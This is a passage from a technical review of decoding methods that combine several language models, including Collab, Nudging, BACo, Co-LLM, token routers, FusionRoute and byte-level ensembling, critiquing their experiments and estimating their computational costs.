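*Collab* illustrates the method with a chat model and a chemistry model taking turns to explain a chemical process. Its experiments instead pair general chat models of about 7 billion parameters, and both models in each pair are built from the same base model, either Mistral 7B or Qwen2 7B. The experiments test whether switching improves chat responses, but provide little evidence about combining different kinds of expertise.

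Four set-ups use prompts from Berkeley Nectar, a dataset of dialogues and questions. The other three use HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. In all seven, the target reward comes from a reward model built on Mistral 7B.

One set of baselines is each model alone, guided by the target reward with the method from *Transfer Q*. The other baseline is a version of best-of-N that samples ordinary responses from the individual models and keeps the one with the highest target reward. GPT-4 compared the responses, and the last three columns give the percentage of comparisons that *Collab* won or tied.

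| Set-up | Prompts | First model | Second model | Against first | Against second | Against best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nectar | Zephyr α | Starling α | 70.78 | 67.41 | 68.54 |
| 2 | Nectar | Zephyr α | Zephyr β | 71.89 | 63.56 | 69.24 |
| 3 | Nectar | Zephyr-Qwen-2 | Dolphin-Qwen-2 | 69.38 | 55.10 | 61.22 |
| 4 | Nectar | Dolphin-Mistral | Starling α | 60.00 | 65.00 | 66.32 |
| 5 | HH-RLHF | Zephyr α | Starling α | 57.14 | 58.69 | 50.00 |
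| 6 | HH-RLHF | Dolphin-Mistral | Starling α | 64.28 | 61.05 | 73.75 |
| 7 | HH-RLHF | Zephyr-Qwen-2 | Dolphin-Qwen-2 | 59.42 | 71.92 | 65.00 |

#### Average reward

Chakraborty and colleagues plot average reward for six set-ups, and *Collab* had the highest in all of them. They leave out set-up 3, where GPT-4 gave *Collab* its lowest rate against a single model. Their main result is an average reward up to 1.56 times that of the best earlier decoding method.

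That ratio is hard to interpret. Before plotting the averages, Chakraborty and colleagues subtracted the lowest reward obtained on the dataset and rescaled the results so that *Collab* scored 1. The subtraction removes the arbitrary zero of the reward scale, but it makes the ratio depend on the worst response. Suppose *Collab* averages 3 and a baseline averages 2. If the lowest reward is 0.2, the ratio is 1.56, but if it is −5, the ratio is 1.14. The reported 1.56 probably comes from the rescaled rewards. If so, the size of the gain is unknown, because the paper doesn't give the averages before rescaling.

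As in the ARGS tests, the same reward model steered and scored the text, so a higher average score is weak evidence of better responses.

#### GPT-4's ratings

GPT-4 was not used in the steering, so its ratings are better evidence. It scored each pair of responses from 1 to 10 on qualities such as relevance, accuracy and insight. The average rate in each of the last three columns is between 63% and 65%, which looks like a moderate advantage.

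But these rates, like those for ARGS, count ties as successes, and Chakraborty and colleagues do not report ties separately. If a fifth of the comparisons were ties, two equally good methods would each get 60%, and five of the 21 rates are below that. The 50% against best-of-N in set-up 5 means *Collab* lost half the comparisons, so it can't have won more often than it lost.

The number of comparisons is also unclear. Chakraborty and colleagues report using 300 randomly chosen prompts, which would make every rate a multiple of one third of a percentage point, but only four of the 21 rates are. The three rates in set-up 3 match 34, 27 and 30 successes out of 49, to within rounding. Perhaps the researchers dropped prompts for which GPT-4 gave no usable rating. With 49 prompts, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, compared with less than 6 for 300 prompts.

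The ratings suggest that GPT-4 often judged the *Collab* responses to be at least as good as the alternatives, but they don't show that the responses better match the target preference. Testing that requires judges that reflect the target preference and weren't used to steer decoding. These could be human annotators from the target group or a reward model trained on a separate set of their comparisons. A small set of trusted labels, like the one Wang and colleagues use to fit weights, could show whether the target reward should be used to steer decoding at all.

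#### Other measures and sample responses

In three set-ups, Chakraborty and colleagues also measured how rarely the responses repeated phrases and, using a model that turns sentences into vectors, how close they were in meaning to the prompt. *Collab* did best on both, though neither shows whether a response is correct.

In one sample, *Collab* correctly answered 0 when asked what 10 + 10 + 10 − 30 equals, while both single models answered −10. Some of the other sample responses in the appendix appear under the wrong question. Under a question about what the digit 2 looks like, the second model's response answers a grammar question from the next example. Under the grammar question, the first model's response is about the digit 2. These copying errors make the baselines look worse than they are. *Collab* describes a 2 as "a horizontal line with two vertical strokes", so choosing each token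 by expected reward didn't prevent an obvious mistake.

### Whether switching does the work

The target reward has most of the influence on *Collab*'s output, but it also influences the output of the single-model baselines. Comparing *Collab* with these baselines doesn't isolate the effect of the second model, because two other things also change.

The first is the amount of search. With two models, the program compares 20 candidates per token instead of ten. The best-of-N baseline probably uses far less computation than either, though Chakraborty and colleagues don't state N.

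The second is the rule for choosing a token. *Transfer Q* weighs a token's value against its probability, while *Collab* ignores the probabilities once a token is among the ten candidates. In the earlier example, a single model gave "dirt" a probability of 0.50 and a value of 0.2, and "calcium" a probability of 0.05 and a value of 1.7. With α = 1, the rule in *Transfer Q* gives "dirt" a score of log 0.50 + 0.2 = −0.49 and "calcium" log 0.05 + 1.7 = −1.30, so the highest-scoring token is "dirt". The rule in *Collab* would pick "calcium" even if this were the only model. Some of the extra reward may therefore come from giving probability less weight rather than from switching models.

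One of the paper's tests partly controls for both changes. Chakraborty and colleagues ran *Collab* with two similar models and again with two diverse ones. Both runs used the same rule and presumably the same number of candidates, but the diverse pair earned a higher average reward. This is the paper's best evidence that a second model contributes something of its own.

But this is only one comparison, and the paper doesn't name the similar models. The result also doesn't fit well with set-up 2, which pairs two versions of Zephyr and has some of the highest rates in the table. In a further test, the average reward rose with the number of diverse models, but each added model also brings ten more candidates per token.

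Chakraborty and colleagues do not report how often the program switched between models. This would be useful to know too, since a response written almost entirely by one model involves little collaboration.

A builder can separate the possible causes by running four versions on the target task, all with the same selection rule and 20 rollouts per token:

- One model proposes 20 candidates and finishes each of them.
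- One model proposes ten candidates, both models finish each one, and the program uses the higher value.
- Both models propose ten candidates, and one model finishes all of them.
- Both models propose ten candidates and finish their own, as in *Collab*.

If the first version does as well as the last, the second model isn't needed. If only the second version matches the last, the gain comes from better endings. If only the third does, the gain comes from the extra tokens. The versions should be scored with the trusted judgement, not the reward that guides their decoding.

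A comparison with unguided models is also worthwhile. Xiong and colleagues tested *Collab* on maths, code and instruction following, and in each of the two model families its average score was lower than the best single specialist's.

### What one response costs

*Collab* defines each value as an average over continuations, but it doesn't give the number of continuations, their length or the time per response. Its appendix mentions only the hardware, two Nvidia RTX A6000 graphics cards. The best guide to these missing details is *Transfer Q*, which comes from some of the same researchers and uses the same number of candidates, α and length limits. Its algorithm samples one continuation for each candidate and uses that continuation's reward as the value.

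A single rollout gives a noisy estimate of a candidate token's expected reward. Suppose 19 candidates are equally good and one is better by one standard deviation of the rollout rewards. If the noise is normally distributed, using one rollout per candidate identifies the best token only about 23% of the time. Using ten rollouts per candidate raises this to about 88% but takes ten times the computation.

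Even one rollout per candidate takes a lot of compute. With two models, ten candidates each and a response of 200 tokens, the program needs 2 × 10 × 200 = 4,000 rollouts. On average, about 100 tokens remain, so the rollouts contain about 400,000 tokens, or 2,000 for every token in the response. The reward model must also score 4,000 texts. With the same number of tokens, the two models could write 2,000 complete responses for best-of-N to choose from.

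The number of generated tokens grows with the square of the response length, because a longer response needs more rollouts and each one is longer. At the experiments' limit of 2,048 tokens, one response would require generating about 42 million tokens. If the two cards together produced 2,000 tokens per second, that would take nearly six hours, compared with a little over three minutes for the 200-token response.

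The experiments therefore probably used short responses or shortened rollouts. Xiong and colleagues say *Collab* generates only "a few more tokens" after each candidate. This takes much less compute than full rollouts, but the reward model then has to score unfinished text.

### Getting the values more cheaply

Several methods, some older than *Collab*, could reduce this computation. These estimates are for the same 200-token response with two models and ten candidates from each.

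| Approach | Rollouts | Generated tokens | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rollouts at every token | 4,000 | 400,000 | Cost |
| Rollouts of at most 20 tokens | 4,000 | under 80,000 | Scores unfinished text |
| Choosing among 16-token blocks | 260 | 27,000 | A bad choice lasts for 16 tokens |
| Full rollouts at 8% of tokens | 320 | 32,000 | Must know which tokens matter |
| Trained scorer | 0 | 200 | Needs training for each target reward |

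The fourth row is based on a measurement by Du and colleagues. They took correct responses from a 72-billion-parameter model and checked whether smaller models would have chosen the same next token, given the same preceding text. On two sets of maths problems and one of coding problems, a 0.5-billion-parameter model matched 92% to 95% of the tokens. If models of such different sizes agree this often, most rollouts in *Collab* are probably used on tokens where the choice of model hardly matters.

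A program can't look up the important tokens in advance, as Du and colleagues could, but it could run the rollouts only where the models' most probable tokens differ. This shortcut is safer when the target is a correct answer than when it is a style, because two models can easily agree on a phrase that the user dislikes.

Du and colleagues also measured how accuracy changes when a smaller model takes over for a while before the 72-billion-parameter model continues. Handing over a single token to the 0.5-billion-parameter model made no measurable difference. Handing over 64 tokens lowered accuracy by 9.44 percentage points with that model and by 1.50 points with a 7-billion-parameter model. Choosing a model for a whole block at a time is therefore reasonable when the models are all fairly capable, but riskier when one is weak at the task.

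Trained scorers, like the one Mudgal and colleagues built before *Collab*, remove the rollouts. *Collab* would need a separate scorer for each model, because each score assumes that a particular model writes the rest of the response. The scorers would also need retraining for each new target reward, and avoiding retraining is one of the main attractions of combining existing models.

The autoregressive reward model from *GenARM* needs no rollouts either, and *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends the approach to models that also read images. The switching rule could use the *GenARM* model's token scores, but a token would then get the same score whichever model proposed it. The second model could still contribute new tokens, but the scores would no longer reflect its ability to write better endings.

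Xiong and colleagues train a router in advance to choose the model based on the text so far, so decoding requires no value estimates, candidate lists or rollouts.

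## Switching by a simple rule or a trained router

*Collab* needs rollouts to choose a model for each token. A switching rule can avoid rollouts by using only what the models already output at each step, such as the probability of a model's most likely next token. Some rules need only a threshold and no training. A router has to be trained, but it can learn subtler choices.

### Calling the aligned model when the base model is unsure

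In *Nudging*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) combine a large base model, which has only learned to continue text, with a small aligned model, meaning one tuned to follow instructions. The base model writes by default:

1. The base model proposes the next few tokens.
2. The program finds the first position where the base model's top token has a probability below a threshold γ. It keeps the tokens before that position and drops the rest.
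3. The aligned model writes one word there. Using whole words lets models that split text into different tokens take turns.
4. The base model continues from the longer text.

Each time the aligned model takes over, it also drafts a short continuation. If the draft reaches an end-of-sequence token, the program adds the whole draft and stops.

The rule works because a base model tends to be unsure at the positions where tuning changes the text. With Llama 2 on school maths, the base and aligned versions disagreed more than 90% of the time when the base model's top probability was below 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 flagged only 11% of all positions but caught over 80% of the positions where the aligned model's choice was outside the base model's top three. Most of the words the aligned model adds are openings, list numbers and transitions such as "So, let's", which a small model can supply about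 as well as a large one.

These are average scores on 11 tests of reasoning and knowledge:

| Family | Large base model | Small aligned model | Nudging | Large aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B, 7B) | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 2 (27B, 2B) | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo (7B, 1B) | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

As with proxy tuning, the small aligned model is the fairer baseline, and Nudging beats it by 9.5 to 15.4 points. On a smaller sample of the same tests, Nudging also beats proxy tuning and token-by-token averaging by about 5 to 10 points. Fei and colleagues picked the thresholds that gave the best results (0.4 for Llama 2 and 0.3 for the others), but values from 0.2 to 0.5 all worked well.

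The two models can come from different families. When the 7B Llama 2 chat model nudged the 27B Gemma 2 base model, the pair solved 65.3% of school maths problems, compared with 48.5% for the 70B Llama 2 chat model. Much of that lead probably comes from Gemma 2 being newer, since the 2B aligned Gemma 2 model solves 63.8% alone.

Only about 10% of the final tokens come from the aligned model. That is enough to change an answer's layout, but it may be too little when the target preference applies to every sentence, such as a preference for simple vocabulary. Fei and colleagues also do not settle how well the rule works when tuning has added skills like maths or coding.

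### The same signal with the opposite rule

*Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces BACo, which pairs a base model with its aligned version to get answers that are both good and varied. When asked for ten answers to the same prompt, the base version of Llama 3 8B gave an average of 8.1 distinct answers with an average reward of 1.28, while the aligned version gave 2.6 with an average reward of 7.62.

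BACo's basic rule lets the base model write when its top probability is below γ, and the aligned model write otherwise. Nudging makes the opposite choice, calling the aligned model when the base model's top probability is below the threshold. When a base model is unsure, several continuations are plausible, so this is a good place to vary the answer or fix its style, depending on the goal. A builder can use uncertainty to find where the models are likely to differ, but not to determine which model better fits the target preference.

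The best version adds a rule about content. If the aligned model's top token is punctuation or formatting, the aligned model writes it, and otherwise the uncertainty rule decides. (An appendix words this differently and lets the base model write whenever its own next token isn't punctuation. Then γ would affect little except punctuation, so the first wording is the one to implement.) Three further rules keep the text from falling apart:

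- The aligned model always writes the first token.
- The program switches models only between words.
- A response can end only when the end-of-sequence token is the aligned model's top choice.

Changing γ trades quality against diversity. Wang and colleagues measure this trade-off by coverage, the area under the resulting curve, on a scale from 0 to 1. They average coverage over 22 pairs of quality and diversity measures. On three sets of open-ended prompts, the best BACo rule scored 0.403, compared with 0.261 for Nudging and 0.186 for the aligned model at different temperatures.

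Four human annotators found BACo's answers more varied than the aligned model's in 79% of comparisons on one prompt set and 64% on another. They also rated the quality of BACo's answers higher, 4.04 versus 2.83 out of 5 on the first set, although a reward model scored the two about equally. Perhaps the variety affected how the annotators judged quality.

The comparison with a random rule is less flattering. These coverage scores are for one of the prompt sets:

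| Which model writes | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 0.493 | 0.409 |
| Uncertainty rule | 0.433 | 0.397 |
| Uncertainty and punctuation rules | 0.495 | 0.452 |

Choosing a model at random for each token beats the uncertainty rule and comes close to the best rule. Sampling from a randomly chosen model gives the same distribution as averaging the models' probabilities, so simple averaging achieves most of what BACo does on this measure. The best rule leads more clearly on a second measure, the share of the best available trade-offs that each method supplies. For variety of meaning, it supplied 31% and the random rule 17%.

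BACo also depends on a real difference between the models. When Wang and colleagues applied the best rule to two aligned models, coverage fell from 0.474 to 0.014. With γ set high, some responses stop too soon, such as a joke that ended after "Here's one for ya."

### Learning from text when to switch

Learned switching between language models largely goes back to Co-LLM, which Shen, Lang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Learning to Decode Collaboratively with Multiple Language Models*. A small base model works with a larger or more specialised assistant. Training changes only the base model.

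Nobody labels which model should write each token. Co-LLM instead treats this choice as a hidden variable and estimates d, the probability that the assistant should write the next token. It computes d from the base model's internal state with one extra layer that has a single output. The probability of the next token z after the text s is then

$$P(z \mid s) = (1 - d(s))\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(z \mid s) + d(s)\,\pi_{\mathrm{asst}}(z \mid s)$$

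The likelihood of a whole text is the product of these probabilities. Training adjusts both the base model and d to raise this likelihood for ordinary example answers. Suppose the base model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.1 and the assistant gives it 0.8. With d = 0.2, the combined probability is 0.24, and raising d to 0.9 increases it to 0.73. When the base model gives the correct token the higher probability, lowering d increases the combined probability. Example answers alone are therefore enough for the system to learn when to switch.

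The formula is average mixing with a weight that changes at every token. During decoding, the method switches between the models instead of mixing them. It uses the assistant's top token when d is above a threshold η and the base model's top token otherwise. Shen and colleagues chose η for each task on a small validation set. To speed up training, they first fitted d to rough labels that marked the positions where the assistant's top token was right and the base model's was wrong. Keeping those labels fixed gave 40.0% on school maths, against 45.0% when training could revise the choices.

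The main experiments used Llama 2 7B as the base model.

| System | School maths, % | Competition maths, % |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned 7B model alone | 34.5 | 7.6 |
| Llemma 34B, an untuned maths model, alone | 14.5 | 6.3 |
| Co-LLM with Llemma 34B | 43.5 | 24.5 |
| Co-LLM with untuned Llama 2 70B | 45.0 | 15.1 |
| The same, with the assistant switched off | 33.0 | 6.4 |
| Tuned Llama 2 70B alone | 52.5 | 11.7 |

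In the row with the assistant switched off, the newly trained base model does no better than ordinary tuning, so the improvement comes from combining the models. The school maths figures come from only 200 problems, but the pattern is the same on the 750 competition maths problems.

Choosing at random which model wrote each token scored only 17.0% on school maths. Random switching may be nearly good enough for varied open-ended answers, but one wrong token can ruin a calculation. In one example, the base model alone worked out 5³ × 5² as 125. When the assistant wrote about 40% of the tokens, the answer was correct at 3,125. The assistant alone gave no useful answer because it had never learned to follow instructions.

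Shen and colleagues name two weaknesses. The best threshold differs between tasks, and a single bad token from the assistant model can spoil the rest of the output. In one example, a generated recipe got stuck listing cups of chopped herbs.

### Routers for a small and a large model

Many later routers aim to save computation by having a small model write most of the text and a large one help with the difficult tokens. *TokenRouter* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for running such methods and describes how five of them switch between models. The entropy in the table measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens.

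| Method | When the first model hands over | When the second hands back |
|---|---|---|
| R-Stitch | Its entropy is high | Its entropy is low |
| CITER | A trained router has low confidence in its token | After one token |
| R2R | A trained router predicts that its token will change the reasoning | After one token |
| Co-LLM | d is above the threshold | After one token |
| ME | At random after every token, according to fixed weights | The same |

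ME is average mixing done by random switching. *R2R* (2025) routes each token using a six-layer network that takes as input the small model's internal state, its 100 highest logits and the token it has just chosen. According to Fu and colleagues, it matched the quality of a 32-billion-parameter model while sending that model only 5% of the tokens and leaving the rest to a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Routing whole questions required sending about 40% of them to the large model.

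Some methods switch less often. *RelayGen* (2026) switches at selected discourse cues in the reasoning. It needs no trained router, but finding the right cues for each pair of models takes about 100 minutes of calibration. In *Don't Throw Away Your Pretrained Model*, Feng, Yu and colleagues (2025) train a separate language model to decide whether a pretrained or an aligned version writes the next segment. Across 18 datasets, their method beat eight other ways of combining models by an average of 12.9%.

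Two other 2026 routers use more direct training signals. AlphaRouter uses tree search and the final reward for the whole answer to learn when to switch, while RelayLLM trains the small model itself to request help when needed.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureBridge*, focus on which token to insert once the large model has been called. The large model's favourite may skip a step that the small model needs. Since the small model writes what follows, they train a scorer to judge each candidate by how well the small model can continue from it:

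1. Each model proposes its eight most probable tokens.
2. The large model writes a full solution from the same point, and the program keeps it only if the final answer is correct.
3. The program places each candidate in front of the same stretch of that solution, 64 tokens long in the final version, and measures how probable the small model finds the stretch.
4. The scorer learns to predict these results from the text so far and the candidate alone, so decoding needs no solution to look at.

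With Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 32 billion parameters, this raised average accuracy on five maths tests from 37.3% to 50.4%, inserting an average of 4.8 tokens per problem. Ranking the same candidates by the large model's probabilities gave 47.2%. Letting the large model write everything after the first request gave only 48.4%, possibly because the limit of 4,096 tokens per answer cut some of its solutions short.

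Li and colleagues compare candidates using correct solutions, which works better for maths than for matters of taste. To use this method for a preference such as "clear to a twelve-year-old", a developer would first need responses that someone had judged good.

### Adding a correction to the chosen expert

With pure switching, if the chosen expert ranks the wrong token first, greedy decoding writes it. In FusionRoute, the router is itself a language model and can correct the expert. Xiong and colleagues used three experts, tuned for maths, coding and following instructions. Each token takes four steps:

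1. The router reads the text so far and produces a score for each expert, along with its own logits for the next token.
2. The program picks the expert with the highest score.
3. It adds the router's logits to that expert's logits.
4. It writes the token with the highest total.

Suppose the text is "The white crust is", the router has picked the chemistry expert, and only three next tokens are possible.

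| Next token | Expert | Router | Product | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sodium" | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.090 | 0.31 |
| "calcium" | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.180 | 0.61 |
| "dirt" | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.08 |

The expert alone would write "sodium", which it favours over "calcium" by two to one. The router favours "calcium" by four to one, so the combined odds are two to one for "calcium". If the expert had favoured "sodium" by ten to one, the same router would not have changed the result. The router can also replace a correct choice with a wrong one in the same way.

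This is product mixing with weights that sum to two, which would make already likely tokens even more likely if the router were an ordinary language model. The router therefore has to learn what to add, which it does in two phases.

#### Learning to choose an expert

The router starts as a copy of the instruction expert. In the first phase, it trains on 200,000 example answers, mostly learning both to predict the next token itself and to score the experts.

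The routing loss applies only at positions where the experts' top tokens differ. Without this restriction, commas and common words, which all the experts predict equally well, would dominate training while teaching the router nothing about which expert to choose. At the remaining positions, the program combines the experts by product mixing, using the router's scores w as weights, and penalises a low probability for the correct token:

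$$L_{\mathrm{route}} = -\sum_{t \in S} \log \pi_{\mathrm{mix}}(y_t \mid y_{<t}), \qquad \log \pi_{\mathrm{mix}} = \sum_i w_i \log \pi_i$$

S is the set of positions where the experts disagree. The total loss is the ordinary next-token loss plus one third of the loss above. The printed formula does not rescale π_mix so that its probabilities sum to one. Without this step, setting every weight to zero would bring this added loss to zero, so an implementation should include it.

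As in Co-LLM, training mixes the models but decoding picks only one.

#### Learning to correct it

The second phase combines another 100,000 example answers with 100,000 preference pairs. For the pairs, training uses a version of direct preference optimization, the method that Rafailov and colleagues derived from the exact solution. The loss is −log σ(A + B), where σ is the sigmoid function and

$$A = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y_w)\,/\,\pi_{r0}(y_w)}{\pi_r(y_l)\,/\,\pi_{r0}(y_l)}, \qquad B = \beta \log \frac{\pi_e(y_w)}{\pi_e(y_l)}$$

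In these formulas, y_w is the better response, y_l is the worse one, π_r is the router's language model, π_r0 is that model after the first phase, and π_e is the expert chosen at each token. Training changes A but treats B as a constant.

B makes the router's updates largest where the expert is weak, because the size of each update is proportional to 1 − σ(A + B). A is zero at the start of training. With β = 0.1, as in the experiments, if the expert's log probability is 30 higher for the better response than for the worse one, B is 3 and the factor is 0.05. If it is 30 lower, B is −3 and the factor is 0.95, so the update is about 20 times as large.

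However, B also depends on response length. Longer responses have lower total probabilities, and B does not correct for this. If the better response is 60 tokens longer and each extra token has a log probability of −0.5, the expert looks 30 points worse even if it writes both responses equally well. Using preference pairs whose two responses are similar in length would reduce this problem.

The preference loss doesn't update the layer that scores the experts. Xiong and colleagues found that routing often got worse when it did. Training on the example answers still updates this layer, which keeps it compatible with the rest of the router as those other parts change.

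#### What the correction adds

The ablation compares the full method with a router that only picks experts. The scores are fractions of correct answers.

| Test | Llama 3, routing only | Llama 3, full | Gemma 2, routing only | Gemma 2, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Competition maths (MATH500) | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Coding (MBPP) | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
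| Coding (HumanEval) | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Instructions (IFEval) | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Average | 0.522 | 0.566 | 0.384 | 0.426 |

The correction helps mainly with code and instructions, and hardly at all with maths. But the routing-only version uses the router from the end of the first phase, so it lacks both the second phase of training and the added logits.

A second ablation tests the preference training by having GPT-4o compare responses to 500 general prompts. The full method had a substantially higher win rate against a tuned single model than the version that stopped after the first phase. Again, that version also wasn't trained on 100,000 example answers, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the preference pairs. The 500 prompts come from the same collection as the example answers, so they are a weak test of how the method handles unfamiliar requests.

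### How much of the gain is tuning

FusionRoute keeps the experts fixed but trains a router to combine them. The router is a full language model, with 8 billion parameters in the Llama set-up, trained on 300,000 example answers and 100,000 preference pairs. A new target preference would require new pairs and another round of training. Adding an expert would also require more training, at least for the layer that scores the experts. Xiong and colleagues argue that routing alone can't guarantee good results, but avoiding that limit takes most of the work that combining models at decoding time was meant to save.

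It also raises the question of whether the newly tuned model accounts for most of the performance. Xiong and colleagues tuned a single model from the same starting point with the same two kinds of training and ran it without any experts.

| | Llama 3 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction expert, the starting point | 0.512 | 0.290 |
| Routing only | 0.522 | 0.384 |
| Tuned single model | 0.536 | 0.394 |
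| Full FusionRoute | 0.566 | 0.426 |

Tuning alone achieves 44% of the full method's gain over the starting point with Llama 3 and 76% with Gemma 2. In both families, the tuned single model beats routing without correction. The full method beats the tuned model by about 0.03, but it runs two models for each token instead of one. A builder who already has 400,000 suitable training items should therefore tune one model first, then check whether adding the experts is worth the extra computation.

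The experiments don't test switching off the other models after training, which was informative for Co-LLM. Running FusionRoute's final router alone would show how much of each answer depends on the experts. Pairing it with one fixed expert would show whether choosing an expert for each token matters once the correction is applied.

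## Running several models together: tokenizers, memory and cost

FusionRoute runs two models for every token, while plain mixing runs every model in the pool. Speed matters only if the models can work on the same text, which depends on what the program can access in each model and how each model splits text into tokens.

### What the program needs from each model

Mixing needs three things from every model: the probability of every possible next token, the ability to continue an answer another model began, and a vocabulary that matches the others'. A builder who downloads the models gets the first two automatically. A commercial service may return only the few most likely tokens, or only text, and may not accept a partial answer to continue. Services differ and change their terms, so it helps to check the exact model's current documentation before choosing a method.

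| What the service returns | What still works | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for every token | Every method | – |
| Probabilities for a few top tokens | Threshold rules, choosing among the listed tokens, average mixing with a small error | Exact product mixing, conversion to bytes |
| Text that continues a supplied beginning | Average mixing by random draw (described below), routers that don't use this model's probabilities | Product mixing, corrections added to this model's logits |
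| Complete answers only | Choosing among whole responses | Every token-by-token method |

A short list of tokens harms product mixing more than average mixing. If a chat service gives "calcium" a probability of 0.001 but leaves it off the list, the mixer may treat that probability as zero. With two equally weighted models, this lowers the average by only 0.0005 but rules the token out of the product.

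Nudging and Co-LLM need probabilities from only one of their two models while decoding, so the other model could run on a service that returns only text. Each switch to that model would then require a separate request, with its own delay.

Each model can have its own instructions and chat format, as long as the answer so far is the same for all of them.

### When two models split a word differently

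In an example from *When to Ensemble* (Yun, Ki and colleagues, 2025), one model writes the name "Sofia" in pieces, starting with "So", while another has a single token for the whole name. If the pool picks "So", the second model has to continue from a sequence its own tokenizer would never produce. Its next token is a stray "Ã", and the error can then repeat through the rest of the answer.

The effect on the probabilities can be large. In an example from *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model gives " world" a probability of 0.03 after "Hello". If the text already contains " wor" as a separate token, the model gives "ld" a probability of only 0.0005.

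How often two models split a word differently depends on the pair. On 5,000 common English words, Yun and colleagues found that any two of InternLM3, Qwen2.5 and EXAONE 3.5 split only 40% to 60% of the words identically, while Qwen2 and Llama 3.1 agreed on more than 99%. A builder can run the same count on text from the target task in a few minutes.

#### A joint vocabulary

GaC merges the models' vocabularies into one list and maps every distribution onto it. UniTE does this only for each model's most probable tokens, which takes less work. Both methods make it possible to add up the probabilities, but the selected token can still be one that another model would never produce at that point.

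This hardly matters for short answers. When the models answered general-knowledge questions directly, UniTE scored 69.4%, slightly above the better model's 68.9%. When InternLM3 and Qwen2.5 wrote out their reasoning on competition maths, UniTE scored 59.6%, compared with 74.8% for InternLM3 alone.

Differences in how models split words may not explain the whole loss. UniTE also lost 5.9 points on school maths with Qwen2 and Llama 3.1, which split nearly all words the same way. That count excludes numbers, though, which the two models may split differently.

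#### A shared numerical space

DeePEn represents the tokens of every model in one shared numerical space, merges the distributions there and converts the result back into each model's vocabulary. This avoids matching tokens by spelling. But the pool still writes whole tokens, so the "Sofia" problem remains, and the program has to convert large vocabularies at every step. Yun and colleagues identify this kind of alignment as the main source of overhead in combining distributions across vocabularies.

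#### Bytes

The most thorough fix is to have all the models predict the next byte, which in plain English text is the next character. The program keeps track of every token that could cover the unfinished text, instead of giving a model the unfinished fragment as a token. Suppose the answer so far ends in "So", and a model's only likely tokens starting with "So" are "Sofia", with probability 0.3, and "Sophie", with probability 0.1. The next byte is then "f" with probability 0.75 and "p" with probability 0.25. Every model can supply such a distribution, so the program can mix the distributions directly.

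*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* tests this by averaging three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters from different families. The average beat the best single model on five of seven tests, by up to 3 points, and fell 0.9 points short on the other two. The method works with the tokenizers of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-V3, among others, but not with those of Gemma or Kimi K2.

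The main drawback is speed, because the model has to run for each character, and an English token covers about four and a half characters. Writing 512 bytes with an 8-billion-parameter model took 13.7 seconds instead of 2.85. Other implementations are much slower. *TokSuite* (2025) reports that an older exact conversion needed several hours for 40 examples, compared with a few minutes for standard evaluation. Chan and colleagues' byte-level version of sequential Monte Carlo took 76 to 155 seconds per answer with ten drafts. On the same hardware, one model alone wrote a short data file in about 0.3 seconds.

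### Running only one model per token

Even with a shared vocabulary, running time can grow faster than the number of models. In tests by Chan and colleagues, combining two distributions token by token took six to eight times as long as running one model, although two models should only double the time. The rest is probably overhead from moving the distributions between graphics cards, since the models ran on two cards and a third combined their predictions.

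Average mixing can avoid most of this work. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models*, draw one model at random for each token, with probabilities equal to the mixing weights, and sample the token from that model alone. (This is the method called ME among the routers above.) The proof that this gives exactly the average takes two lines:

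$$P(z \mid s) = \sum_i P(\text{draw model } i) \times P(\text{model } i \text{ writes } z \mid s)$$

$$\phantom{P(z \mid s)} = \sum_i w_i\, \pi_i(z \mid s)$$

In the vinegar example, choosing between the chat and chemistry models with a fair coin toss produces "eats" with probability 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.375, the same as the average.

The experimental results are consistent with the proof. Across two pairs and two trios of models and four tests, the random draw stayed within 1.4 points of the computed average. With a general and a mathematical Qwen model, the two methods solved 83.0% and 83.1% of school maths problems, against 79.8% for the better model alone. Fu and colleagues tried several weights and reported the best results, so the reported gain over the single model is probably slightly too high.

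The random draw was 1.78 to 2.68 times as fast as running the models one after another, with the largest speedups for three models. It was about 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast as running them at the same time on separate cards, which is a stronger baseline.

#### Updating each model's stored context

A language model stores intermediate results for every token it has processed, usually called the key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text at each step. When models take turns generating tokens, the idle models' caches lack the tokens generated by the others. Updating every cache after each token would mean running every model at every step.

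Fu and colleagues delay the update until the program next draws the model. If a model last ran 12 tokens ago, it processes the 12 missing tokens in one pass and then predicts the next one. This takes hardly longer than an ordinary step, because most decoding time goes to reading the model's parameters from memory, and one pass reads them once however many tokens it covers. Any switching method or router can do the same.

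The delay reduces the number of passes but not the amount of arithmetic, because a model still has to process all the earlier text when it is next used. A server that already processes many requests in each pass should therefore gain less.

#### Where the random draw fails

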